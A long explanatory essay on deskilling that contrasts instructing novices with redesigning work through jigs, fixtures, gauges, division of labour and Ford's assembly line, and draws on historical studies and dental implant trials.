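# Deskilling by redesigning work instead of instructing workers

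## What redesigning work means, and how it differs from instruction

Deskilling is the lowering of the skill a worker needs to produce an acceptable result. Manufacturers have pursued it for more than a century, mostly because skilled people are expensive, scarce and slow to train. Writers on labour often use the word to criticise an employer for degrading a craft and the person who practised it. Here it describes only a change in the job. A job has been deskilled if it needed a trained machinist last year and a newcomer can do it acceptably this year.

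A novice, someone without training or experience in a task, can become able to do skilled work through either instruction or redesign. Instruction means telling or showing the novice what to do. Redesign means changing the work until the novice's existing abilities are enough, for example by splitting the job into smaller tasks (as the American engineer Frederick Taylor urged), building special tools, or altering the process or the product. An AI system that has knowledge but can't do physical work can immediately instruct any number of people. But if novices can do a job only after it is redesigned, that knowledge achieves little until somebody has made the tools, which takes time, money and skilled people.

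### Where skill sits

Manual skill involves perceiving the state of the work (such as whether a drill is upright or has begun to slip), judging what to do about it, controlling the movement of hand and tool, and recovering when something goes wrong. David Pye, a British craftsman and writer, called work that depends on all of this the workmanship of risk. In his definition, quoted in *The Art of Workmanship* by the furniture school Rowden, the quality of the result is not settled in advance and depends on the maker's "judgment, dexterity and care". In the opposite case, which Pye called the workmanship of certainty, the equipment fixes the result before the work starts. A fence that keeps a saw cut straight, or a stop that halts a drill at the right depth, moves a job some way towards certainty. Without such controls, a piece can spoil because the maker lacks skill, attention drifts, or the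 grain of the wood suddenly changes, as Mortise & Tenon Magazine's *The Risk is to the Object Itself* points out.

Skill can be built into instructions, tools and products, so the worker doesn't always need to have it. Once somebody has found the right drilling speed and written it down, the worker can follow the instructions. A depth stop on the drill removes the need to judge when a hole is deep enough. If a part has one corner cut off so that it fits only one way round, the person assembling it doesn't have to know which way is right. Somebody still has to find the speed, set the stop and design the part.

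### Four holes in a plate

Suppose a steel plate needs four holes for the four bolts that fix it to a machine. If a hole is too far from its specified position, its bolt will not go in. Nobody hits a dimension exactly, so the drawing permits some deviation, called the tolerance. An old shop manual, Chest of Books' *Jigs And Fixtures Part 5*, gives the example of a ground part with a tolerance of 0.0005 inch (about 0.013 mm) either way. Any piece within those limits counts as exact for commercial purposes. Drilled holes usually have a much larger tolerance.

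A worker who measures and marks coats the plate with a thin layer of blue dye, scribes lines at the stated distances from the edges, and takes the point where two lines cross as the centre of a hole. The worker then places a centre punch, a pointed steel rod, on the crossing and taps it with a hammer to leave a dimple. Without the dimple, the drill bit can "walk" away from the mark, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Part Layout*. Then the worker clamps the plate and drills, and does all of this for each of the four holes.

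In *Hole Layout experiment* (2019), a thread on a forum for hobby machinists, an amateur who claimed no great skill marked, punched and drilled holes in steel strip and measured the results. The standard deviation of the placement error was about 0.016 inch (0.4 mm), and the amateur said the holes were often visibly off. This is only one person's result, but the allowances in Engineers Edge's *Machinist Drilled Hole Tolerance Capabilities Chart per. AND10387* are of a similar order. Its recommended position tolerance for punched and drilled holes is 0.080 inch (2 mm) in normal work and 0.020 inch (0.5 mm) in tight work.

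With instruction, the tools stay the same and an experienced machinist stands beside the novice and explains the work. Much of the trade is easy to put into words, such as the order of the steps, the dimensions and which bit to start with. The amateur's error fell to about 0.012 inch after switching from a thin pilot drill to a centre drill, a short bit for starting holes. Other parts are harder to explain. One experienced member of the forum advised dragging a very sharp punch along a scribed line to feel where it crossed the other line. The amateur understood the advice but still didn't know how to scribe a line deep enough to feel, or how to find the intersection of two of them.

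The adviser could not hand over tacit knowledge, the know-how that a skilled person has but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell". His first example was a cyclist who keeps his balance with no idea, or an entirely wrong one, of how he does it. Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully explain because the teaching depends on the pupil's intelligent and dexterous effort. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to say. Studies of a worker's motions can identify some of the movements, which may help in training, but the pupil must still find the knack of coordinating them. Attention to the movements can even do harm, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball. A voice that keeps directing a novice's attention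 to the angle of the wrist might do similar harm at the drill.

Polanyi's argument shows only that words leave a gap for the pupil to close, not that instruction fails. The size of the gap depends on the task, and for some tasks it is tiny. Pupils close it all the time, usually with practice.

The third way of drilling the plate uses a jig, a device that holds a workpiece and guides the tool. A fixture holds the workpiece in a set position but doesn't guide the tool. Jones (1920) made this distinction in *Jig and Fixture Design*, an American engineering manual, but admitted that workshops often blurred it. A jig for the plate could be a second, thicker plate with a hardened steel sleeve, called a bushing, at each of the four hole positions, plus stops for the edges of the work and a clamp. The novice pushes the plate against the stops, closes the clamp and lowers the drill through each bushing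 in turn, without needing the dye, scriber or punch. In a box-shaped version that Jones described for a part with four small holes, a central pin enters a hole already in the part, a hinged cover swings down and latches, and the drill passes through bushings in the cover. He wrote that with such devices the pieces come out alike "even with the employment of unskilled labor".

Engineers Edge recommends a position tolerance of 0.025 inch (0.6 mm) for a bushed drill fixture in normal work and 0.008 inch (0.2 mm) in tight work, well under half the allowance for marking by hand. These are design guidelines and don't compare novices with machinists, but the way a jig works explains the gain well enough. The person who built the jig has already measured the positions, and the bushing keeps the drill from wandering. A jig can also make some mistakes easier to notice. Jones preferred jigs with four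 feet to those with three because a metal chip under one foot makes a four-footed jig rock, while a three-footed jig tilts without anyone seeing it.

The operator still needs some skill, or at least some care. Chest of Books' *Jigs And Fixtures* warns that an unskilled operator can ruin many pieces by leaving chips on the locating points or clamping the work badly. The manual also notes that a bushing must be slightly wider than its drill, which leaves some play that the drill can pass on to the hole.

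A gauge lets a worker check whether a dimension is acceptable without measuring it. If a pin of the smallest permitted diameter fits into a hole and a pin just over the largest does not, the hole is acceptable. Dies and molds give a part its shape, by pressing or casting, so that the operator does not have to. A press with the right die could punch all four holes in one stroke, eliminating the drilling. Tooling means all the jigs, fixtures, gauges, dies and molds that a manufacturer makes for one product.

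### A test for telling the two apart

Instruction is telling or showing a worker what to do while the job itself stays the same. Redesign is changing the division of tasks, the tools, the process or the product so that the job needs less skill. In a real workshop the two come together, since somebody has to explain the jig, so it is easy to credit one with the other's effect. They can be separated by changing only the tool, then only the instructions, and seeing which change lets a novice succeed. Sometimes the answer is clear in advance. A McGraw Hill text on jigs gives the example of a hole at 45 degrees into a round bar, which may be impossible to drill without a jig, however good the instructions.

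Dentists have run something close to the first half of this test. A dental implant is a metal post that replaces the root of a tooth, and the dentist must drill a hole for it at the right place, depth and angle. A surgical guide is a drill jig, a template that sits on the neighbouring teeth and steers the drill through a metal sleeve. *Accuracy assessment of implant placement with versus without a CAD/CAM surgical guide* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2023) tested 10 specialists and 60 final-year dental students who had never placed an implant. Each participant placed the same implant in copies of one resin jaw, once freehand and once through a guide, in random order. The students had the same instruction both times. They had all taken the theory course and seen a live demonstration, and while they drilled they could consult the specialists' instructions and a video showing the drilling sequence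 and the correct location, angle and depth.

| Average distance from the planned position | Freehand | With guide |
|---|---|---|
| Students, at the mouth of the hole | 1.05 mm | 0.64 mm |
| Students, at the tip of the implant | 1.63 mm | 1.09 mm |
| Specialists, at the mouth of the hole | 0.60 mm | 0.52 mm |
| Specialists, at the tip of the implant | 0.78 mm | 0.88 mm |

With the guide, the students' accuracy did not differ significantly from the specialists'. The specialists showed no measurable gain from it, although with only ten of them a small gain could easily have gone undetected. The guide had the best position for the implant built in, as agreed by the ten specialists. Working freehand, each person had to estimate that position from the model and the scans, though the students had seen the agreed plan beforehand. The guide therefore replaced some of the judgment as well as the steering,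 and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A jig for the steel plate would also replace both, since it has the measurements built in.

Dynamic navigation is the closest match for the other half of the test. A screen shows the dentist where the drill is relative to the plan, but nothing physically holds the drill on course. In *Does dynamic navigation assisted student training improve the accuracy of dental implant placement*, 21 postgraduate students new to implant surgery had a median error at the entry point of 3.79 mm freehand and 1.29 mm with navigation. Every student worked freehand first, so practice may account for part of the gain. *Influence of experience on dental implant placement* compared the two kinds of help among three novices and three experienced practitioners. Navigation produced better angles than a guide that controlled only the first, narrow drill, though it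 took longer than working freehand.

Good live guidance can beat a partial jig, at least in a small trial. But navigation provides much more than verbal instruction. The equipment tracks the drill and measures its error during the work, which a colleague at the dentist's shoulder could not do by eye. The dentist still steers the drill by hand, but a machine now does much of the perceiving. It therefore seems best to apply the test to each component of a skill separately, which makes the harder cases manageable.

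### Hard cases

A checklist is a form of instruction. Taping "clean the stops, seat the plate, close the clamp" to the drill press doesn't change the plate, the drill or the novice's hands. If a checklist for marking out replaced the jig, the novice would have to use the scriber and punch again. A checklist can help people remember steps, which even experts forget, but it doesn't make their hands steadier. When a checklist ends with "try the gauge in each hole", that line is still instruction, although the gauge itself is part of the redesigned work.

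A projected spot of light that shows where to drill is harder to classify as redesign or instruction. Doshi, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Use of projector based augmented reality to improve manual spot-welding precision*, tested a similar aid for welding on a General Motors Holden production line in Australia. Two operators had 180 seconds to load a car panel, make 62 spot welds and six stud welds, and unload it. They worked from memory, with physical guides for only some of the welds. When projectors marked the weld positions on the metal, the standard deviation of weld placement fell from 4.08 mm to 1.94 mm. The operators already worked on the line, so the trial does not show what a novice could do.

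Using the light to mark the hole on the steel plate would redesign only part of the drilling task. The worker would no longer have to measure or mark the hole's position, and no wording of the instructions could have removed those steps. But the light wouldn't help the worker control the drill, and the bit could still drift off the mark. Such a light also takes more equipment and setup than spoken instructions. At Holden, the panel was clamped in a fixture, and the engineers hung two projector enclosures of about 80 kg each from a beam and matched the projected image to the shape of the panel.

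Making a part fit only one way round is redesign, and it needs no instructions. Jones reported that workers in shops with a lot of cheap labour often put pieces into jigs upside down, which spoiled work that had already taken hours of machining. His rule was to make the jig "fool-proof", so that the piece can only go in the right way. On the steel plate, an off-centre pin would be enough. Unlike a sign reading "this side up", the pin works even when a tired novice at the end of a shift isn't paying attention. It prevents only that one mistake, and only if the designer has thought of the mistake beforehand. Jones offered twenty rules for designing jigs and fixtures, but he held that no set of rules could cover every case and that the result depended above all on the designer's judgment.

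## Dividing a skilled job into simple tasks

An employer can redesign a job without any new tools by splitting it among several people. The Scottish economist Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with the example of a pin workshop, in a chapter that Econlib reprints as *Of the Division of Labor*. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Smith had seen a poorly equipped shop where ten men made more than 48,000 pins a day, or about 4,800 each. He thought an untrained person working alone could not have made twenty in a day, and perhaps not even one.

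Smith's explanation was that workers who repeat one operation become more dexterous, lose no time changing tasks, and think of machines for the work they do all day. His evidence on dexterity came from nail-making. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, and one who sometimes made them could make eight hundred to a thousand. Boys under twenty who had never had another trade made more than 2,300. Smith thought nail-making far from simple, so the boys were skilled, but their skill was narrow and they had gained it without learning the rest of the blacksmith's trade.

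Smith's pin shop is weaker evidence for the division of labor than it looks. He compared experienced men who had some machinery with people who were untrained in the trade and unfamiliar with its machines. Training and equipment must account for part of the difference in output.

Smith also left out the gain that the English mathematician Charles Babbage, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), considered the most important. Someone who does a whole job needs enough skill for its hardest part, and the employer pays for that skill during the easy parts too. An employer who divides the job can buy "precisely that quantity" of skill that each process requires. Writers on industry still call this the Babbage principle.

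Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which two need a skilled worker at $40 an hour and eight need only someone at $20. If the skilled worker does everything, the labour costs 10 × $40 = $400. If the employer divides the job, it costs 2 × $40 + 8 × $20 = $240. The employer saves money without anyone working faster, and would break even if the cheaper workers took sixteen hours over the simple part. Babbage made a similar calculation for pin-making, where wages ran from 4½ pence to six shillings a day. He estimated that the labour would have cost three and three-quarter times as much if the best-paid worker had done every step at the same speed.

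The employer needs enough work to keep everyone busy. In the example, one skilled worker can supply four helpers, and the five finish five jobs in a ten-hour day. With only three helpers, the skilled worker must spend two hours a day on simple work, and each of the four jobs they finish costs $250. Babbage warned that a factory whose workforce is not a whole multiple of the ideal crew will produce at a higher cost, though he admitted that no large establishment could follow the rule strictly.

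Dividing the job lets novices do the eight hours of simple work, but the other two hours are as hard as before. To reduce those as well, the employer has to change something else, such as the tools. Ford's assembly line and the factories that broke up skilled jobs during the Second World War combined division with such changes.

### What American agents measured in the 1890s

In 1894 the US Congress told the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to investigate how machinery had changed the labour of making things. His department published the study, *Hand and Machine Labor*, in 1899. It covered 672 precisely specified products, 626 of them manufactured goods. For each product, Wright's agents compared an old-fashioned workshop with the most modern factory they could find, and recorded every operation, who did it, with what tools, and how long it took. The tables were too complicated for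 the statisticians of the time to summarise.

More than a century later, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) analysed a digitised version in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*. In one example, making 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes took 72 tasks by hand and 173 in a factory, where 80 of the tasks used steam power. The shoemaker spent about 54 minutes a pair tracing the customer's feet and carving lasts, the wooden forms on which he built the shoes. The factory bought lasts in standard sizes, so its shoes no longer followed the shape of one person's feet. Across all the manufactured goods, machine methods cut total labour time to about a seventh.

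Steam power explains only part of the time that factories saved. *Mechanization Takes Command?* (2022) compares only operations that existed in both hand and factory production. Factories took an average of 17 percent of the time hand workers needed, and powered machinery accounted for between a quarter and a third of the improvement. Almost half of these operations used no power in the factory, yet workers did them faster there too.

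*De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2024) examines skill using 4,398 matched operations from 550 products. It sorts the workers' job titles with a classification that grew out of the 1910 census. In that scheme, skilled workers had long training or an apprenticeship. Semi-skilled operatives needed little or no preliminary training and only moderate judgment or dexterity, much like a novice after a short introduction.

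| Average share of working time by skilled workers | Hand methods | Machine methods |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,398 operations | 44% | 13% |
| The 2,432 that factories ran with power | 44% | 8% |
| The 1,966 that factories did without power | 43% | 18% |

Less skilled workers usually replaced skilled ones either completely or not at all, and in 30 percent of the operations they replaced them completely. These averages count a two-minute operation as much as a two-hour one. When Atack and colleagues weighted the operations by time, the fall was smaller, from about 37 to 16 percent.

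They then estimated how much of the deskilling came from power. Simply comparing operations with and without power could mislead, because factory owners chose which operations to mechanise. So a team member who knew the history of technology, without looking at the study, sorted the verbs in the task descriptions by whether machines of the 1890s could do them. Machines could do some "cutting" and "sewing", but hardly any "marking" or "finishing". Using only the differences in mechanisation that this sorting predicted, the team found that power made an operation about 10 percentage points more likely to lose skill. Factories used power in 55 percent of operations, so power raised the share of all operations that lost skill by about 5.6 percentage points (0.101 × 0.553). Since 35.7 percent of all operations lost skill, power explains about 16 percent of the deskilling.

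Division of labour was associated with much more of the deskilling than power was. The average worker did 49 percent of a product's operations in the hand workshop and 9 percent in the factory. In a broader regression, this difference accounted for about 45 percent of the deskilling. The share attributed to power fell to 8 percent, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Atack and colleagues do not claim that the 45 percent is a causal effect. The factories also made batches about fifteen times as large, and they may have differed from the workshops in other, unrecorded ways.

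The sample has other weaknesses. The agents looked for the most advanced factories, so the figures probably exaggerate the change in manufacturing as a whole. For about three-quarters of the products, they found no hand workshop still operating nearby, so they had to rely on old records or track down people who had once done the work.

A job title is also a better guide to the worker's skill than to the difficulty of each operation. A shoemaker counts as skilled whether he is stitching a sole or polishing it. If a factory gives the polishing to an operative, the skilled share falls, although polishing was never hard. Some of the measured deskilling therefore comes from reassigning easy work, as Babbage described, and we cannot tell from the figures how much came from making hard operations easier. Some of the operatives' tasks were also hard. Atack and colleagues quote a 1912 description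 of a man trimming half-made shoes against a fast-moving blade, which took skill and close attention because a small slip would cut into the upper.

### Taylor's planning office

Most of the factory records in the study date from 1894 to 1898, before Frederick Taylor had published the main accounts of his method. Taylor also wanted to divide work by separating deciding how to do a job from doing it. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he described how an observer would watch ten or fifteen people who were especially good at a job, break it down into elementary movements and time each one with a stopwatch. The observer would then drop the useless movements and combine the quickest into a single method.

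At Bethlehem Steel in Pennsylvania, Taylor concluded that labourers moved the most material when each shovelful weighed about 21 pounds, so the company supplied small shovels for heavy ore and large ones for ashes. A planning office decided in advance who would do which job, in what order and by what method. Each worker then received a card with instructions on what to do, how to do it and how long it should take. Foremen taught the method, and workers who met the time earned a bonus.

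The card and the foreman's lessons are instruction, while the shovels are redesign. The planning office is also redesign, because it moves decisions from the worker to someone else. Taylor usually introduced all of these together with higher pay, so his output figures cannot show which part worked.

Taylor's experiments on cutting metal show how much research a single line on an instruction card can require. A machinist at a lathe has to choose how fast to turn the workpiece and how far to advance the tool with each turn. Taylor counted twelve variables that affect these choices, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. He and his colleagues worked on the problem, with interruptions, for about 26 years. By his account, they recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments, cut more than 800,000 pounds of steel and iron into chips, and spent $150,000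 to $200,000. The mathematician Carl Barth put the results into special slide rules. Taylor wrote that any good mechanic could use them to find the right settings in less than half a minute.

The machinist could then read two numbers from a card instead of relying on years of experience. But the numbers were correct only for tools of a known steel and shape. They would often have been wrong if machinists had kept grinding their own tools, so Taylor also moved that work to a central tool room.

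Taylor's best-known story is about instructing a worker, with almost no redesign of the job. In 1899, labourers at Bethlehem were carrying 92-pound bars of pig iron up a plank into railway cars. Taylor wrote that they averaged 12½ tons a day each, and that he picked out a strong man, whom he called Schmidt, and had a supervisor with a watch tell him when to lift, walk and rest. Schmidt loaded 47½ tons on the first day and kept up the pace, for $1.85 a day instead of $1.15.

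In *Taylor's Pig-Tale* (1974), Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared Taylor's versions of the story with his assistants' records and concluded that he had made much of it up. The assistants had watched a gang of strong men load iron at top speed, scaled the result up to a full day and taken off about 40 percent for rest and delays. They had not derived the target from a science of fatigue. The real Schmidt, a labourer named Henry Noll, did load very large amounts, but he was working for a piece rate that other men had refused. Even if Taylor's account were accurate, it would be poor evidence about skill, because carrying iron up a plank takes mostly strength, and Taylor had also changed the pay and chosen the man.

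### Cheaper labour or control

Harry Braverman, an American publisher who had trained as a coppersmith, drew on both Babbage and Taylor in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that employers divide work largely to control it. Buying a worker's time doesn't determine how much work gets done in it. A craftsman who alone knows how to do a job can also decide how long it takes. If managers collect that knowledge and move the planning into an office, they can set the pace themselves and fill the simplified jobs with lower-paid workers who are easier to replace. Taylor's writing supports this reading. He complained that skilled machinists deliberately worked slowly, and he wanted managers to gather the knowledge that had belonged to the workmen.

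Critics replied that skill requirements rose elsewhere. Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, found that the artisans' share of American manufacturing jobs fell during the nineteenth century, while the shares of less skilled production workers and white-collar staff grew. According to Katz and Margo's figures, as cited by Atack and colleagues, the share of skilled manual workers fell by 17 percentage points between 1850 and 1910. The share of operatives and labourers rose by only 7 points, and office staff and managers accounted for the other 10 or so. In the economy as a whole, Katz and Margo found no deskilling between 1850 and the early twentieth century. The share of low-skill jobs fell, the share of middle-skill jobs held steady and the share of high-skill jobs grew.

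Factories also created work that hand workshops had never needed. New tasks made up a third of all factory tasks in the 1899 study, and Atack and colleagues found that engine attendants, foremen and inspectors did many of them. Their later figures on deskilling leave these tasks out because hand production had no equivalent. A count of operations on the product could also easily miss the toolmakers and setters the operatives relied on.

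Braverman had anticipated part of this reply. A rise in the average does not help a craftsman whose own job has lost its skilled content. He also distrusted the census categories behind such averages, which ranked a truck driver above a man who drove a team of horses simply because the truck was a machine. His objection applies to any long series built on job titles, but it weakens the comparison of matched operations less, because Atack, Margo and Rhode put operatives and labourers together in the less skilled group.

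Deskilling can occur within particular operations while skill rises across the economy, and the evidence supports both. The employers' motive is harder to establish, because an employer who wanted cheaper labour and one who wanted control would both split up the craftsman's job and hire operatives. The fall from 44 to 13 percent is consistent with either motive. Braverman's argument suggests that employers might have kept dividing work after it stopped saving money, but this can't be tested because Wright's agents recorded no prices, revenues or costs other than labour. The original survey forms gave the firms' names and addresses, which could have helped show whether employers divided work further where craftsmen had unions or went on strike, but Congress ordered the forms destroyed.

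## Jigs, fixtures and the assembly line

After an employer divides a job, tooling can make the remaining hard operations easier, because a worker using a good fixture no longer has to decide where to position the workpiece.

### Six points of contact

A loose block of metal can move in six ways. It can slide left or right, forward or back, and up or down, and it can rotate around each of those three axes. Without a fixture, a machinist has to get the block's position right in all six before cutting, usually by measuring, nudging the block and measuring again.

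Six points of contact can replace this work. Engineers call the arrangement the 3-2-1 principle, which IEEE, a professional body for engineers, describes as the theoretical basis of fixture design. The operator first sets the block down on three small buttons. These keep it from sinking or tipping, which prevents three of the six movements, but it can still slide and spin. Pushing one side of the block against two pins stops the spin and fixes its sideways position. The block can now only slide along the pins, and one more pin at the end stops that. A clamp then holds the block against all six points during the cut.

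Three buttons are better than four here because a slightly uneven block sits firmly on three, like a three-legged stool on a rough floor. With a fourth button, the block could rest on any three of them, and its position would depend on how the operator clamped it.

A good fixture still repeats any error in the surfaces it touches. If the side of a casting is 1 mm out, a hole located from that side will also be 1 mm out. Choosing these surfaces is therefore part of the toolmaker's job. *Principles of Interchangeable Manufacturing* (Buckingham, 1921), an American engineering manual, warned that a dimension can be right for one set of holding points and wrong for another.

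Once the fixture has placed the work, the bushing of a drill jig guides the drill to make a straight hole. For a flat surface, slides carry the cutter or the work in a straight line. For an irregular shape, a machine can copy the outline of a model. The operator then only has to load the part, start the cut and take the part out.

### Making any pin fit any hole

Cutters wear and materials vary, so even guided tools don't make identical parts. Suppose a pin has to turn in a hole of about 10 mm. The designer decides that the gap between them, called the clearance, must be at least 0.05 mm so that the pin turns freely, and at most 0.15 mm so that it doesn't rattle. The difference, 0.10 mm, is all the variation that the two parts can share. If each gets half, the limits are:

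| | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hole | 10.00 mm | 10.05 mm |
| Pin | 9.90 mm | 9.95 mm |

The largest pin in the smallest hole has a clearance of 10.00 − 9.95 = 0.05 mm, and the smallest pin in the largest hole has 10.05 − 9.90 = 0.15 mm. Any pin within its limits will therefore work in any hole within its limits, even if different factories made them.

The workers who make these parts can check them with go/no-go gauges. A 10.00 mm plug must enter the hole and a 10.05 mm plug must not. The pin must pass through a 9.95 mm gap but not a 9.90 mm one. A novice can learn this test in minutes, but somebody has to make the gauges much more accurately than the parts and replace them when they wear.

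Without limits on the size of each part, a workshop may end up with a 9.97 mm pin for a 9.96 mm hole. A fitter, a skilled worker who files parts until they go together, then has to judge where to remove metal and how much. Buckingham defined interchangeable manufacturing as machining parts within limits that let workers assemble them "without fitting or further machining". Controlling the sizes during machining removes the need for the fitter's skill.

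A Ford booklet of 1923, reproduced in *Ford Dealers Handbook*, claimed that quantity production depended on "absolute accuracy" in every part. Buckingham thought it was a mistake to pursue exact sizes, and wanted designers to allow as much clearance as the mechanism could stand. He observed that manufacturers usually loosened their first tolerances during production and rarely had to tighten them. He also distinguished an inventor's design, which only has to work, from a manufacturing design, which a factory can make cheaply in large numbers. Changing the drawing may therefore remove the need for some of the accuracy that seems to demand skilled workers.

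### Pulley blocks and rifles

The Royal Navy's block mills at Portsmouth used guided cutting on a large scale a century before Ford. A block is a pulley in a wooden shell, used for hauling ropes. Nelson's *Victory* needed more than a thousand, and the Navy bought about 100,000 a year during the Napoleonic Wars, according to the Science Museum's *Ship’s rigging pulley block shaping machine, 1700-1799*.

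The engineer Marc Brunel designed a series of machines for the work, and Henry Maudslay built them. To make a shell, workers passed a piece of elm through separate machines that sawed it to size, bored it, cut the slot for the wheel, removed the corners, shaped the outside and cut the groove for the rope. *Block Machinery*, an old encyclopedia article, describes how the shaping machine held ten blocks between two spinning wheels while a slide carried the cutter along a curve. The man running it didn't have to judge the curve, as a carver would. But workers still finished the shells and assembled the blocks by hand.

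*The Portsmouth Block Mills* (Coad and Guillery, 2003) repeats a claim that ten unskilled men with these machines could replace 110 skilled blockmakers. The claim probably exaggerates Brunel's contribution, because the Navy was already buying blocks made partly by machine. According to *Block-Machinery*, an 1823 encyclopedia article, Walter Taylor of Southampton, who had patented an improvement to the pulley wheels in 1781, supplied nearly all the Navy's blocks and used water power to cut timber and shape shells.

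The Admiralty ordered work on Brunel's scheme to begin in August 1802, and the first machines were running by the following summer. Only in September 1807 were Brunel and Samuel Bentham, the official in charge of naval works, confident that the mills could meet all the Navy's needs. In 1808, 45 machines produced 130,000 blocks.

A wooden pulley works even if it fits loosely. The lock of a musket, which fires the charge, needs a closer fit because its small metal parts have to engage with one another. Armourers filed the parts of each lock to fit, so a part from one musket might not work in another. After the War of 1812, the US Ordnance Department wanted muskets that soldiers could repair with spare parts.

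The historian Merritt Roe Smith described one of the first successes in *Harpers Ferry Armory and the New Technology* (1977). John Hall, who had invented a breech-loading rifle, went to the federal armory at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, in 1819 with a contract for 1,000 of them. He built metal-cutting machines, a large set of gauges, and fixtures that located each part from a single reference point, and he put boys to work on some of the machines. The order took about five years. In the winter of 1826–27, government inspectors took a hundred of the rifles apart, mixed up the pieces and reassembled them into rifles without filing.

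At the armory in Springfield, Massachusetts, Thomas Blanchard mechanised the shaping of wooden gunstocks, which craftsmen had carved by eye. His lathe, patented in 1819, had a wheel that followed the surface of a rotating model and guided a cutter to carve the same shape from a rough piece of wood. By the late 1820s he had built fourteen machines that cut the outside of the stock and the recesses for the metal parts.

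The two armories did not make an ordinary musket with interchangeable parts in large numbers until the mid-1840s, about thirty years after the Ordnance Department set out to get one. The government could pay for such a long effort, but private firms often found it cheaper to keep their fitters. David Hounshell found in *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984) that Singer was making about half a million sewing machines a year in 1880 while its workers still filed parts to fit. A factory with enough fitters can therefore reach a very high output without interchangeable parts.

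### Highland Park

Henry Ford recalled in *My Life and Work* (1922) that his company had first looked for skilled machinists, then found that there were too few and that production didn't need them. Much of this move away from skilled labor took place in the machine shops and foundry at Highland Park, near Detroit, where the company made the Model T.

Soldering the 95 tubes of a radiator by hand had taken skill and patience. Ford's engineers built a machine that assembled 1,200 radiator cores in eight hours, and a conveyor then carried the cores through a furnace that soldered them. Two men had dipped each rear axle into a tank to enamel it. With a new machine, one man hung the axle on a moving chain, and the tank rose to immerse it. Each such machine suited only one part of one model, which became a serious problem when Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927.

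The journalists Horace Arnold and Fay Faurote recorded Ford's factory in detail in *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (1915). Most factories kept all their lathes in one place and all their drills in another. Ford placed machines in the order in which a part needed them, which cut the distance an engine's cylinder casting travelled during machining from 4,000 feet to about 334. Workers inspected or gauged each casting 21 times along the way. About 120 inspectors by day and 100 by night went from machine to machine and, when they found a fault, corrected the tool setting or called someone who could, so the operator didn't have to notice that a cutter had drifted.

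Machining spoiled less than 0.5 percent of the cylinder castings, whereas the foundry lost about 8 percent of those it moulded. Fixtures and gauges may have controlled cutting better than Ford's methods controlled pouring, though these castings were difficult for any foundry. The foundry had also lost most of its skilled jobs. In 1910 it employed skilled moulders and labourers, who did everything by hand. By 1922, according to Ford, moulding machines had reduced the share of thoroughly skilled workers to about 5 percent, and everyone else did a single operation that took at most two days to learn.

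Ford also published estimates of how long it took to become proficient in the company's jobs:

| Training needed | Share of jobs |
|---|---|
| Up to one day | 43% |
| One day to one week | 36% |
| One to two weeks | 6% |
| One month to one year | 14% |
| One to six years | 1% |

By Ford's count, a novice could learn 79 percent of the jobs within a week. The longest training was for work such as toolmaking. Ford did not define proficiency or explain how the company had measured it. The percentages also count kinds of job rather than workers, and one kind could occupy one man or hundreds. The company kept only those who learned quickly. Ford wrote that men who hadn't learned their job within a few hours or days would never be of any use.

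Short training also made it easier to replace workers who left. Hounshell put labour turnover in 1913 at 380 percent, so the company had to hire nearly four people a year to keep each job filled. A factory that depended on apprenticeships could hardly have kept running. In January 1914 Ford cut the working day to eight hours and introduced a minimum wage of five dollars a day, and turnover fell steeply. The moving line can't account for all the departures in 1913, because Ford was still introducing it. People also kept leaving after the pay rise. In 1919 the company recorded 30,155 changes in its workforce, including transfers, and about a third were workers dropped for staying away more than ten days without notice.

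### What the moving line added

Ford's engineers tried their first moving line around April 1913, on the flywheel magneto, which generated the current for the engine's spark. Until then, an experienced man had built each magneto alone, completing 35 to 40 in a nine-hour day. The engineers split his job into 29 operations for 29 men, who together made 1,188 magnetos a day.

Arnold and Faurote calculated that the labour in each magneto fell from nearly 20 minutes to 13 minutes 10 seconds, and Ford and later writers repeated the comparison. But the 20-minute figure doesn't match the output figures. A man who made 35 to 40 magnetos in nine hours took about 13½ to 15½ minutes over each. If the output figures are right, the first line saved between 2 and 15 percent of the labour, rather than a third.

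The larger savings came from adjusting the line over the following year. The engineers raised it by eight inches and tried different speeds. Sixty inches a minute was too fast and eighteen too slow, so they settled on forty-four. Eventually 14 men made 1,335 magnetos a day, at about five minutes of labour per magneto.

*Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (2021), a museum account by The Henry Ford, describes how the company next put engines and transmissions on lines and then, in August 1913, the chassis. Until then, workers had built each chassis in one place while others brought them parts. In the first trial, a rope and windlass pulled the chassis along a 250-foot line while six assemblers walked with it and picked up parts from piles along the route. This cut the labour per chassis from about 12½ hours, the best result with a stationary chassis, to 5 hours 50 minutes. By the spring of 1914,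 a chain was moving the chassis at waist height, and each man did a smaller part of the job.

| Labour time per unit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Magneto | 13½ to 15½ min (early 1913) | 5 min (1914) |
| Engine | 9 h 54 min (October 1913) | 3 h 58 min (May 1914) |
| Chassis | 14 h (September 1913) | 1 h 33 min (April 1914) |
| Axle | 2 h 30 min (January 1913) | 26½ min (July 1914) |

These are the times Arnold and Faurote reported, except for the first magneto figure, which is recalculated. The total of 2,080 hours for 1,212 chassis on 29 April works out at 103 minutes each, not 93, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. The 93 minutes is the combined time that everyone on the line spent on one chassis, though the museum describes it as the interval between finished cars. At 1,212 chassis in an eight-hour day, Ford was finishing one about every 24 seconds.

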